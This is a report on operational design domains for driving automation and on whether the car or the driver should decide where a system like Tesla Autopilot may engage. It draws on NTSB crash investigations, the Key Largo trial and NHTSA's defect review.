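# Operational design domains in automated driving: who decides when the automation may engage

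## What an operational design domain is, and two ways to decide when automation may engage

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer designed a driving automation feature, including road type, speed, weather, light and traffic. A feature that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead may suit dry motorways with clear lane markings and little else. The same feature may still switch on and work for a while on a country road, but its engineers did not design it for situations such as a tractor pulling out of a field.

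Each time the automation engages, either the vehicle or the driver has to check whether the car is inside the operational design domain. Some manufacturers build the check into the vehicle, which blocks the feature outside the domain. Others describe the conditions in the owner's manual and leave the check to the driver. Much of the evidence on how the two designs have performed comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

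### The definition and its dimensions

The usual definition is in J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. SAE International (2021) defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One example in J3016 is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts from a geofenced port and carries them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. (A geofence is a limit based on location, which the vehicle enforces itself.)

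Each automated driving feature has exactly one operational design domain, which can include many conditions. The feature works as designed only when all of them are met at the same time. For example, a feature that needs lane lines is outside its domain on a motorway where the lines have worn off, even if the road is dry and mapped.

J3016 has little detail on the variables themselves. A fuller list is in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard numbered 34503, which sorts them into three groups:

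- Scenery, meaning everything that stays in place: zones, the type and geometry of the road, its lanes, signs, edges and surface, junctions and roundabouts, and temporary structures such as roadworks.
- Environmental conditions: temperature, wind, rain and snow, particulates such as fog or dust, illumination, and the vehicle's data connections.
- Dynamic elements: the other road users, and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

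ASAM, an association that develops data formats for vehicle testing, says in its *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* that the taxonomy in the ISO standard comes from PAS 1883, a specification by the British standards body BSI.

ISO also calls for objective boundaries, such as a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour rather than "heavy rain". It acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and it uses a separate term, the current operational domain, for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Enforcing a domain means repeatedly comparing those current conditions with the design conditions while the car moves. ISO 34503 doesn't cover the requirements for that monitoring. By contrast, the University of York advises developers to show that the vehicle detects when the defined conditions no longer hold, and that it then hands control back or reaches a safe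 state on its own.

The manufacturer sets the boundary of the operational design domain. The boundary usually reflects what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that it may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management, so a narrow domain is only weak evidence that the system is less capable.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 is better known for its six levels of automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive everywhere a human could). Three of them matter for the cases in this report.

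At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road at all times and handles whatever the system does not. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all of the driving within its domain. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over on request, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 (high automation), nobody has to take over. If something fails or the domain is about to end, the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough, has no level because it intervenes only for a moment.

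The levels describe how the driver and the automation divide the work, but they are a poor measure of how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. SAE International points out that a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task because its domain is much less orderly. An accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its domain.

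J3016's summary table lists the domain as "limited" for every level from 1 to 4. One example of a Level 2 feature is a system that supports the driver on fully access-controlled freeways, where cars enter and leave only by ramps and no traffic crosses. Responsibility for keeping the feature inside its domain shifts from the driver at Level 2 to the system at Level 3. Level 3 and 4 systems monitor their own limits and permit engagement only within them. At Level 2, the driver "determines whether/when engagement and disengagement" is appropriate, and the system's listed duty, apart from steering and controlling speed, is to switch off at once when the driver wants it to.

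This is a description of roles, and J3016 has no legal force. It lists minimum capabilities for each level, so a carmaker can build a Level 2 system that enforces its domain. Drivers also keep their role when they stop performing it. J3016's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives the example of a driver who fails to monitor the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

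There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road anyway and can recognise things that no map contains, such as a school run or a flooded dip. NTSB took the opposite view after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it argued that Level 2 systems have more design limitations than the higher levels, and so need enforced limits at least as much. NHTSA's 2016 policy had applied the domain concept mainly to Levels 3 to 5. NTSB cited a comment on that policy from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, that driving automation systems "should self-enforce their use within the operational design domain". NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 cars limit use of the system to the conditions they designed it for, and that NHTSA develop a method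 to verify this.

The disagreement is over how well drivers understand the automation and how well they monitor it. NTSB cited research showing that drivers do not fully understand what advanced automation can and cannot do, and that people are poor at monitoring automation and at passive vigilance generally. If that is right, a weakness of letting drivers decide when to engage the automation is that a driver who overestimates the system is more likely to switch it on in the wrong place and less likely to be watching when it fails there.

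### Stated domain and enforced domain

For the Williston car, the NTSB distinguished "hard" constraints, which the system imposed automatically, from "soft" ones, which Tesla gave as cautions on the instrument screen and in the manual. The same distinction applies to any car. The stated domain is the conditions of use that the manufacturer gives in the manual or in warnings. The enforced domain is the conditions outside which the car blocks engagement or hands back control, and it can be narrower or wider than the stated domain, depending on the car.

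When the enforced domain is wider than the one stated in the manual, a driver can use the system in conditions that the manual rules out. The 2016 Tesla manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads. The car, however, let the driver use it wherever it detected lane markings, as long as cruise control was on and the driver's seat belt was latched, and did not check the type of road. Tesla holds that the driver determines the operating environment. Other manufacturers enforce limits on road type, and Ford sells one mode with such a limit and one without it in the same car.

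The number of hard constraints is a poor guide to how much of the domain a car enforces. A seat-belt check and a maximum speed are both hard constraints, but neither affects whether a truck can turn across the car's path. An assessment has to identify who checks each condition in the stated domain.

### How each design works, step by step

A car with an enforced road domain usually checks its location first. It finds its position by satellite, matches that position to a stored map and looks up whether the road is on the approved list. It then checks that a forward camera can find lane markings on both sides, that the car is roughly centred between them and that its speed is in the permitted range. Next it checks the driver, for instance by using a camera to confirm that the driver is facing the road. The feature becomes available only if every check succeeds, and the driver still chooses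 whether to use it.

The checks continue during the drive, and when one fails, the car alerts the driver and gives up control. A map can give earlier warning than a camera because it shows where the approved road ends before the car gets there, while a camera detects missing lane lines only once they are gone. At Level 2 a short warning may be enough, because the driver should be watching. A Level 3 system has to detect that its limits are about to be exceeded early enough for a person who has been reading to take over. The automation can continue through brief lapses in the required conditions. In one J3016 example, a Level 3 feature uses its map and the car ahead to drive through a short stretch of faded lane lines, and requests a takeover only when the lines disappear for longer.

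With driver-judged engagement, the car makes fewer checks, and they establish only whether the function can run at all. It checks that lane lines are in view, the speed is in range and the belt is fastened. The driver decides whether the function *should* run on this road, in this weather and with this traffic, and needs to have read the manual and to apply it. The steering function drops out if the lane lines vanish, but it may stay on if traffic lights and driveways appear.

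For road type, at least, this is a design choice rather than a technical limit. The NTSB observed in 2017 that vehicle automation systems could already assess a route and determine whether it suited the domain, and Tesla's system used satellite position, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs. Weather is harder because a map can record features that last for years, such as a lack of junctions, but not fog that formed ten minutes ago.

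Both designs also need a way to tell whether a Level 2 driver is watching the road. A driver monitoring system infers this from sensors. The older method measures torque on the steering wheel, which the weight of a resting hand can supply. NTSB judged it a poor surrogate for attention because driving is mainly a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The newer method points a camera at the driver's face. In the Ford described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a camera on the steering column tracks gaze and head position, and the system issues an alert when the driver looks away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. Gaze is closer to attention than torque is, but it is still only a proxy. The camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one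 looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

Driver monitoring does not keep a car on the roads its automation was designed for, because an alert driver can pass the camera's checks on other roads too. SAE International treats monitoring as a way to counter misuse, including overreliance, where a driver depends on the automation for more than it can do, usually by no longer watching the road.

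### One drive through both designs

Suppose two drivers make the same journey in different Level 2 cars. Both manuals restrict the automation to motorways in clear weather. One car uses a geofence to limit the automation to approved motorways, and the other relies on the driver to judge whether the road is suitable.

On the mapped motorway there is hardly a difference. Both systems find lane lines, both engage, and both drivers are supposed to watch.

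At roadworks, the geofence has no effect because the map still shows a motorway. If cones close a lane or the lines shift, either system may lose track of its position and disengage. If the only change is a lower speed limit and workers behind a barrier, both may continue as before. In either car, the driver has to slow down or take over. Ford's hands-free mode behaves similarly. The NTSB reports that a work zone alone does not disengage it, but lane closures and lane narrowing typically do.

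The two designs behave differently when the drivers leave the motorway for a two-lane road with side turnings. As the approved road ends, the geofenced car alerts its driver, stops steering and keeps the automation unavailable. The other car detects two painted lines and can keep steering. Its driver must now watch for trucks turning across the road, a hazard that the motorway did not have. According to NTSB, Level 2 systems in 2017 could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic, so a driver who had stopped watching could not have relied on the system to prevent a collision.

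Later both cars rejoin a motorway in fog, where the geofence again allows its system to engage. Whether either system engages depends on its camera, which may still detect the lane lines a few metres ahead while fog hides a stationary car further on. Unless the manufacturer has added a visibility check, both cars are outside their stated domain but inside their enforced one. The geofence protected its driver from crossing traffic because it checks road type, but it gives no protection against fog. Under J3016, a Level 3 system in the same fog should detect that its operating conditions are no longer met and request a takeover.

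### A simple model of the risk

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the choice of design matters and what could cancel the benefit.

Take the crash risk from engaged automation as a sum over driving conditions. For each condition, multiply the miles driven with the system engaged by the system's failures per mile, and then by the chance that the driver misses the failure:

risk = sum over conditions of (miles engaged × failures per mile × chance the driver misses a failure)

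Suppose a driver uses the automation for 100 miles, 90 on motorways and 10 on other roads outside its domain. The system fails once in 10,000 miles on motorways and once in 200 miles on the other roads. On both, the driver misses 2% of failures, and each missed failure causes a crash. The expected number of crashes is 90 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 0.00018 on motorways and 10 × 1/200 × 0.02 = 0.001 on the other roads. The other roads therefore account for a tenth of the miles but about 85% of the risk, and a geofence that stops the automation from engaging there removes that share.

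| Design | Failures the driver misses | Expected crashes per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 2% | 0.00118 |
| Other roads blocked | 2% | 0.00018 |
| Other roads blocked, drivers relax | 10% | 0.0009 |
| All roads open, closer driver monitoring | 1% | 0.00059 |

Drivers may be tempted to stop watching a system that engages only where it works well, especially if it also lets them take their hands off the wheel. In the third row, they miss 10% of failures on the motorway, which raises the risk back up to 0.0009 and eliminates 72% of the gain from the geofence. If they missed about 13%, the whole gain would be lost.

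Better monitoring can only partly replace a geofence. Halving the share of missed failures on all roads halves the risk. But matching the geofence by monitoring alone would require cutting that share from 2% to about 0.3%, which would be hard for people whose task is to sit and watch.

The driver's lapses probably depend on the road, but the model treats them as independent. A truck crossing at a junction may leave less time to react than a slow drift towards a lane line, which would make the other roads riskier than they appear in the table. The model also leaves out the risk of driving the ten blocked miles manually. If drivers keep watching as before, the geofence lowers the total only when manual driving on those roads produces fewer than one crash in 10,000 miles.

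## Fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes on roads the manual excluded

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Between 2016 and 2019, three Teslas with Autopilot switched on crashed at junctions in Florida, near Williston, in Delray Beach and in Key Largo. Two of the drivers and a bystander died. Tesla's manuals excluded all three roads, but drivers could still engage Autopilot there.

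The NTSB investigated the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, and its reports record a long disagreement with Tesla over who should decide where Autopilot can run. The Key Largo crash led to a civil trial that ended in a verdict against Tesla in August 2025.

### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A, about five miles west of Williston. The highway has two lanes in each direction and a median about 60 feet wide. Side roads and private driveways open directly onto it, and vehicles can cross it through gaps in the median. An oncoming truck turned left through one of these gaps towards a local road. The Tesla hit the side of the truck's trailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and went underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man who was alone in the car.

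The weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The truck driver should have yielded but did not. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

The car did not react either. Autopilot never identified the truck, the collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. This was a limit of the technology rather than a malfunction. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking, and none had designed the systems in models up to 2016 to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. This weakness would rarely matter on a road with no crossing traffic, which is a good reason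 to restrict such a system to those roads.

Tesla restricted Autosteer to certain types of road only in the manual, and not very clearly. It wrote that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and on the next page that it was for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". US-27A has no such ramps, so the second sentence excludes it. But a driver who remembered only the first might have thought that a four-lane road called US Highway 27A qualified.

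The car's own behaviour could have encouraged that reading. Autopilot used the type of road to cap the speed, but not to decide whether Autosteer could engage. Where it could not detect a speed limit, it held the cruise speed to 45 mph, though the driver could still go faster by pressing the accelerator. Earlier in the trip the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, a two-lane road without a central divider. The software classed this as a "non-preferred" road and allowed at most 5 mph above the 60 mph limit. It classed US-27A, which has a median but where trucks could turn across the road, as a "preferred" road and would have accepted a cruise speed of up to 90 mph, the highest it allowed. Tesla therefore had the information to tell State Road 24 from a motorway.

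Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. While it was active, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total, or about 1% of the time. He may have held the wheel for somewhat longer, because the sensor measures torque and can miss a light touch. Tesla explained this limitation for NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the report on a later crash.

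The car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times during the trip, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime because the driver always applied some torque to the wheel first, which restarted the sequence. Above 45 mph, the first warning came only after one to five minutes without detected torque, during which a car at 74 mph travels between one and six miles.

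Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage to the devices left this uncertain. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits, but it could not tell whether he had never learned of the manual's restrictions or had ignored them. Clearer instructions may help drivers who do not know the restrictions, but they do little for drivers who ignore them.

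The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. Board member Christopher Hart agreed in a separate statement and compared the crash with the early history of automation in aviation. He wrote that airlines and manufacturers had at first automated tasks "because we can" and learned from experience that this did not always make the pilot and the automation work better together.

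In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). A companion recommendation to NHTSA covered verifying those limits (H-17-38).

### Delray Beach, March 2019

About a year and a half later, a 50-year-old Tesla driver died in a very similar crash. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, shortly before first light, his 2018 Model 3 was heading south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. Like US-27A, this road has two lanes each way and a median. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), 34 side roads and driveways join it within five miles, and that stretch has no traffic signals. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The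 Tesla hit the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, went underneath and lost its roof.

Tesla described Autopilot in the car's manual as designed for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no torque on the wheel. Tesla had shortened its alert times since Williston, but at 69 mph the first hands-off alert still came only after about 25 seconds, or almost half a mile of travel. The car therefore gave no hands-off warning. It also did not brake. Its vision system did not consistently track the truck, and emergency braking required matching detections from the camera and radar, which never occurred. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the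 braking for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

The NTSB attributed the Delray Beach driver's inattention to overreliance on Autopilot, as it had at Williston, but with less evidence. The Williston data covered 37 minutes of almost continuous hands-off driving, while at Delray Beach Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds. The driver took this road to work every day, and his wife said he was vigilant when she rode with him on Autopilot. Phone records show no call or text at the time. He clearly did not react to a truck that, in the NTSB's judgement, an attentive driver would have seen in time, but it is less clear that Autopilot was the reason.

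Even so, a limit on road type could plausibly have changed the outcome. Without Autosteer, the driver would have had to steer for those last ten seconds, which would probably have kept his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road. But if the limit had blocked only Autosteer, cruise control would still have held the car at 69 mph, leaving him a few seconds to brake.

The NTSB again named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. This time it listed more contributing factors: a design that let the driver disengage from driving, Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits.

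### How the manufacturers and NHTSA replied

Five of the six manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing about H-17-41. By January 2020 the NTSB had classified the recommendation as "Open—Acceptable Response" for all five, meaning it was satisfied with their plans but had not yet closed the matter. Tesla, the sixth, sent no official reply, and in February 2020 the NTSB changed Tesla's classification from "Open—Await Response" to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

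When the Williston findings came out in 2017, Tesla said that Autopilot "significantly increases safety", according to the Cars.com article *NTSB Operational Design Played Role in Tesla Model S Crash*. It had already changed the software in September 2016, four months after the crash. On preferred roads above 45 mph, the first hands-off alert now came after two minutes, or three if the Tesla was following another car. After three alerts, Autosteer switched off, and the driver could not use it again for an hour or until the next restart. The type of road now affected how soon the car warned the driver, but still not whether Autosteer was available.

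In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that she was "deeply concerned" by the company's "inaction" (IndustryWeek, *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*). In the same letter, she wrote that Tesla had still not officially responded four years after the recommendation (Transport Topics, *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*).

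NHTSA declined to act on H-17-38, telling the NTSB that it had "no current plans" to develop a method for verifying the limits. It said it would use its enforcement powers if it found a trend of safety defects, or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. This fitted the policy of its parent, the US Department of Transportation, which preferred voluntary guidance to "regulations that could stifle innovation". The NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable in August 2018.

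The Florida crashes show a weakness in NHTSA's reply. Emergency braking and Autosteer worked as designed at Williston and Delray Beach, and an agency that waits for systems to malfunction may not act on one that works as designed in the wrong place. NTSB called the approach "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur, and argued that the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted on H-17-38. That is possible, but NHTSA would have had to develop the method, apply it to Tesla and obtain a software change within eighteen months. It would also have needed manufacturers to state their domains in terms that an inspector could test, and "highways" is not such a term. NHTSA later used its defect powers in an investigation that led to a recall in 2023.

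Both recommendations still appear to be open. NTSB's automated-vehicle web page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives a closing date of September 2024 for a related recommendation to the manufacturers' trade associations, but no clear date for H-17-38 or H-17-41. In letters of April 2026, NTSB (2026) classified three other recommendations from the Williston report, all about data, as "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded", but did not classify H-17-38. NTSB's last known classification is therefore "Open—Unacceptable Response" for both Tesla on H-17-41 and NHTSA on H-17-38.

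### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to the driver

Tesla never formally answered H-17-41, but it explained its position to the NTSB during the investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. In a statement that the NTSB quotes, Tesla wrote that under J3016, limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla added that Autopilot was safe on roads with or without a central divider, as long as the driver "remains attentive and ready to take control". It also told investigators that the driver alone was responsible for choosing when to use the system.

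Carmakers have long treated ordinary cruise control this way. A driver can switch it on in a town or in heavy rain, and the manufacturer relies on the driver's judgement. Tesla could also say that it had informed its customers. The manual for the Model X that crashed in Mountain View contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before using Autosteer for the first time, a driver had to accept an on-screen notice that it was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Each time the driver switched it on, the car displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

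J3016 leaves the decision to engage a Level 2 system to the driver, but it does not support the claim that such a system has no domain to limit. The NTSB noted that J3016 gives Level 2 a "limited" domain, and Tesla itself had published design conditions. Assigning the decision to the driver also gives little reason to expect that the driver will make it well.

The NTSB's findings partly support Tesla's claim about attentive drivers. At both Williston and Delray Beach, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have acted in time. But the claim depends on drivers staying attentive, and the NTSB argued that many will not. It cited research in which people who supervise a consistently reliable system become complacent and respond poorly when it fails. If so, Autopilot itself makes drivers less attentive, which undermines Tesla's argument. The NTSB wrote that by relying on drivers who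 are always attentive and know enough to choose the right roads, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse".

Tesla relied on the torque sensor and its alerts to keep drivers attentive, but they did not. The Williston driver kept Autopilot running for 37 minutes with only 25 seconds of detected torque. The Delray Beach driver would have had to let go of the wheel for about three times as long as he did to get a first alert. If Tesla could have ensured attention another way, its case for open roads would have been much stronger.

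Neither side could say how dangerous Autopilot was per mile on roads with crossing traffic. A few fatal crashes show how the system fails there, but not how often, because nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles its customers had driven on such roads without trouble. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report miles driven with automation on. That was one of the three recommendations the NTSB closed as unacceptable in 2026. Without the mileage, nobody can weigh the crashes a road limit would prevent against any that Autopilot might prevent on the same roads.

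On the available evidence, the NTSB has the better argument. Tesla knew that Autopilot could not handle crossing traffic, and its software could recognise many of the roads where such traffic occurs. Its method of checking whether drivers were watching for that traffic was weak. The main drawback of limiting where drivers could use Autopilot would have been that attentive drivers lost a convenience on some roads.

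### Mountain View: a crash on the right kind of road

A limit on road type would not have prevented the crash that prompted Tesla's statement. On 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving a 2017 Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View. Tesla had designed Autopilot for this type of road, a divided freeway with ramps and no crossing traffic, so a geofence limited to such roads would have let the system engage.

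The car was in the second lane from the left, following another vehicle at about 65 mph. Ahead, the leftmost lane split off towards another freeway, and a widening triangle of paved road, called a gore, separated it from the Tesla's lane. A concrete barrier began at the far end of the triangle. The crash then developed in less than six seconds:

- 5.9 seconds before impact, about 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer turned the car left into the gore.
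- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a vehicle ahead. Cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph.
- The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. The driver had not braked or steered, and the car had given no collision warning.

Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost track of the lane or had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore. The line on the right side was worn. The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car steered as it did, and attributed the steering to limitations of the vision software.

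The driver was probably playing a game on his phone, since the game was the frontmost application and the phone's data use matched online play. The car detected no torque on the wheel for 43% of the last minute, but it had not warned him to hold the wheel in the final 15 minutes. When following another car on a divided highway, it gave the first alert only after three minutes without detected torque.

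He also knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had written to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same interchange. Investigators found in the car's data that Autosteer had turned left on two earlier mornings in what appeared to be the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds.

These earlier mornings are unusually direct comparisons with the crash, because the driver and car were the same and the error apparently was too. He dealt with the error easily when he was paying attention, which is consistent with Tesla's argument. But he still stopped watching at a spot where he knew Autopilot tended to fail. This is strong evidence for the NTSB's view that knowing a system's limits does not keep people attentive to them.

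The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Autopilot steering the car into the gore and the driver failing to respond because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It named ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. The driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion had been working, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not replaced it.

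The car was on the right type of road, but Tesla's on-screen notice excluded roads with faded or ambiguous markings, so the car was arguably outside its stated domain at the one spot where the lane line had worn away. A check on the quality of the lane markings might have detected this, but a map of approved highways would not. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate hands-on-wheel alert for when the car detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether this alert would have prevented the crash.

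Between 2016 and 2019, the NTSB investigated four Autopilot crashes. The fourth was in Culver City, California, where a Tesla on a freeway hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph, injuring no one. In all four crashes, the driver had stopped supervising the system. A limit on road type would have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach, but not in the two California crashes. The NTSB chose which crashes to investigate, so this even split does not indicate how crashes divide in general.

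### Key Largo and *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road that ends at a T-junction in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, went straight across the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

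Tesla's manuals specified limited-access highways for Autosteer, but the system needed only lane markings, so it could operate on a road that ended at a stop sign. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. As at Williston, a driver could use the pedal to exceed the speed that the cruise control would hold. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

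Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, after settling with McGee separately. They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately of its dangers. Like the NTSB, their lawyers said Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. They added that Musk's public claims about Autopilot had encouraged drivers to trust it.

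Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding, looking for his phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. It also said that no car in 2019 or 2025 would have prevented the collision.

The fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator seriously weakens any claim that Autopilot should have braked. It matters less to the argument that Autopilot should not have engaged on that type of road, because that argument is about what happened earlier. If the car had refused to steer itself on Card Sound Road, McGee would have had to keep steering, and he might not have bent down to look for a phone at 62 mph. But drivers without automation also reach for dropped phones, so nobody can be sure.

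On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The jury evidently thought a manufacturer can still be responsible even though the driver is responsible for choosing when to use a Level 2 system. But the verdict covered both the design and the warnings, so it is unclear how much weight the jurors gave to the lack of a limit on which roads Autopilot could be used on. The verdict also does not bind other courts or require Tesla to change its software.

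Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026 and left the award in place. Tesla had said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal.

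## The US defect investigation of Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in 2017 without finding a defect, but collisions with parked emergency vehicles led it to investigate Autopilot again. On 13 August 2021 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21020, of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, and widened its scope. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary of the case, the agency wanted to understand how Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision of the car.

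The investigation ended with a recall of about 2 million Teslas in December 2023. The recall changed how Autopilot warns and monitors drivers, but they could still switch it on outside its stated domain.

### How NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes

NHTSA asked Tesla and the makers of comparable Level 2 systems for engineering data, went through individual crashes with Tesla, and tested cars itself. It mainly reviewed 956 crashes, reported through August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two stages of this review.

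The detailed analysis covered 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. Investigators studied video from the cars' cameras, readings from event data recorders (which store a car's speed, braking and steering around a crash) and other logs. The supplemental analysis covered 510 crashes from the following year. Tesla had reported these under the Standing General Order, a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. This evidence is weaker because investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. NHTSA says the supplemental analysis led to similar conclusions.

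| Category | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
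| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: Full Self-Driving Beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 489 crashes and based its findings on the remaining 467. Some of the excluded crashes involved Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla system that NHTSA has investigated separately.

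NHTSA excluded crashes in which another vehicle was at fault, which may have removed some relevant cases. In the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, for example, the NTSB blamed both the truck driver and the inattentive Tesla driver. NHTSA does not explain how it assigned fault. If it excluded similar crashes, the count of 467 understates how often inattention mattered.

### Frontal crashes and the drivers' reactions

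The 211 frontal crashes include the collisions with emergency vehicles that prompted the investigation. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 are also in this group, and 14 people died in them. NHTSA gives 49 injuries for the group, but its table lists them only under the detailed analysis, so the real number is probably higher.

These crashes were severe because the cars hit obstacles at close to full speed. Autopilot could not detect the obstacles or plan a path around them, and the drivers were not watching.

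For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed analysis, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds' warning. A car at 70 mph travels about 510 feet in that time, which is normally enough to stop on a dry road. NHTSA argues that even in the eight crashes with less than two seconds' warning, a prompt reaction could have made the impact less severe.

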